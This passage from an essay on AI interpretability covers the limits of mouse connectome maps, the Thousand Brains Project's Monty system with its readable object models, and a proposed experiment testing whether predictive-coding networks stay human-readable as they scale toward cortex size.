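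These rules describe how the tissue is organized, but no one can use them to look up what the mouse had learned about the world. People have also corrected the software's tracing errors for only a small share of the neurons. The map has nearly 50 times as many connections as a ResNet-18 has weights, and the human cortex has almost 300,000 times as many connections as the map. An AI would be easier to study in one respect, because its overseers could record every unit exactly, change any weight and repeat the experiment, though Jonas and Kording had the same advantages with their simulated chip.

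### Reasons for hope

The cortex looks broadly similar across regions, and some neuroscientists think it repeats one basic circuit. If they are right, working out that circuit would explain how the whole cortex learns and makes inferences. The copies would still learn different contents. One might store the shapes of letters and another the layout of a kitchen, so a reader would have to study both.

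Innate signals, such as the pain and sweetness signals that genes give an animal, have fixed meanings and could help identify some of those contents. In an artificial system, engineers would know what each built-in signal meant, so they could search for the learned units that best predict it and give those units provisional names. This works best for things closely related to the signal. A unit that predicts damage to a robot's hand is easy to find this way, but "cure Alzheimer's" is many steps away from any signal engineers could build in.

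Monty, the first system from the Thousand Brains Project, has the most readable contents. The project grew out of Jeff Hawkins's theory of the cortex. In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Niels Leadholm and colleagues (2025) tested Monty on a standard set of household objects. Monty moves a sensor over an object and records features such as colour and curvature, along with their positions in a reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the object. Its modules, loosely modelled on columns of cortex, can each learn complete objects, and they vote on which object they are sensing and its orientation.

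A person can plot one of Monty's stored objects and recognize a mug. This is possible because Monty's designers made every model consist of features at locations in space, much as AXIOM's designers fixed which numbers represent position and colour. Hawkins argues that the cortex uses reference frames for abstract ideas too. If so, a reader might be able to explore a concept such as "democracy" like a map, but someone would first have to work out what the map's dimensions mean. Monty's results concern physical objects, so they don't test this.

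### Measuring readability as the model grows

To find out whether such models stay readable as they grow, researchers could train the same predictive-coding design with 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion weights, on data varied enough for the larger models to learn more. At each size, they would repeat the naming test proposed for CSCG, in which some readers describe a unit and others use the descriptions to predict when it is active. They would also test networks of the same sizes trained with backpropagation, to see whether predictive coding makes models easier to read.

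The most important measurement is how much readers' accuracy falls with each tenfold increase in network size. Suppose guessing gives 50%, and readers score 90% on a network with 11 million weights. If they lose one percentage point at each step, they would still score 83% after the seven steps to the size of the cortex. If they lose five points, they would score 55%, barely better than guessing. Extending a trend that far would be risky, but a steep fall over the first few steps would already be evidence against being able to read a brain-scale model.

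The researchers should also record how long each description takes. If the repeated circuit helps, readers who have studied a small model should need less time per unit on the next one. The researchers could also build a version of each model that includes signals with known meanings, to test how far from those signals people can still name units correctly. Some readers should try to predict what the whole model will do after a change to one part, since Jonas and Kording's chip study showed how easily a correct record of what breaks can suggest the wrong explanation.
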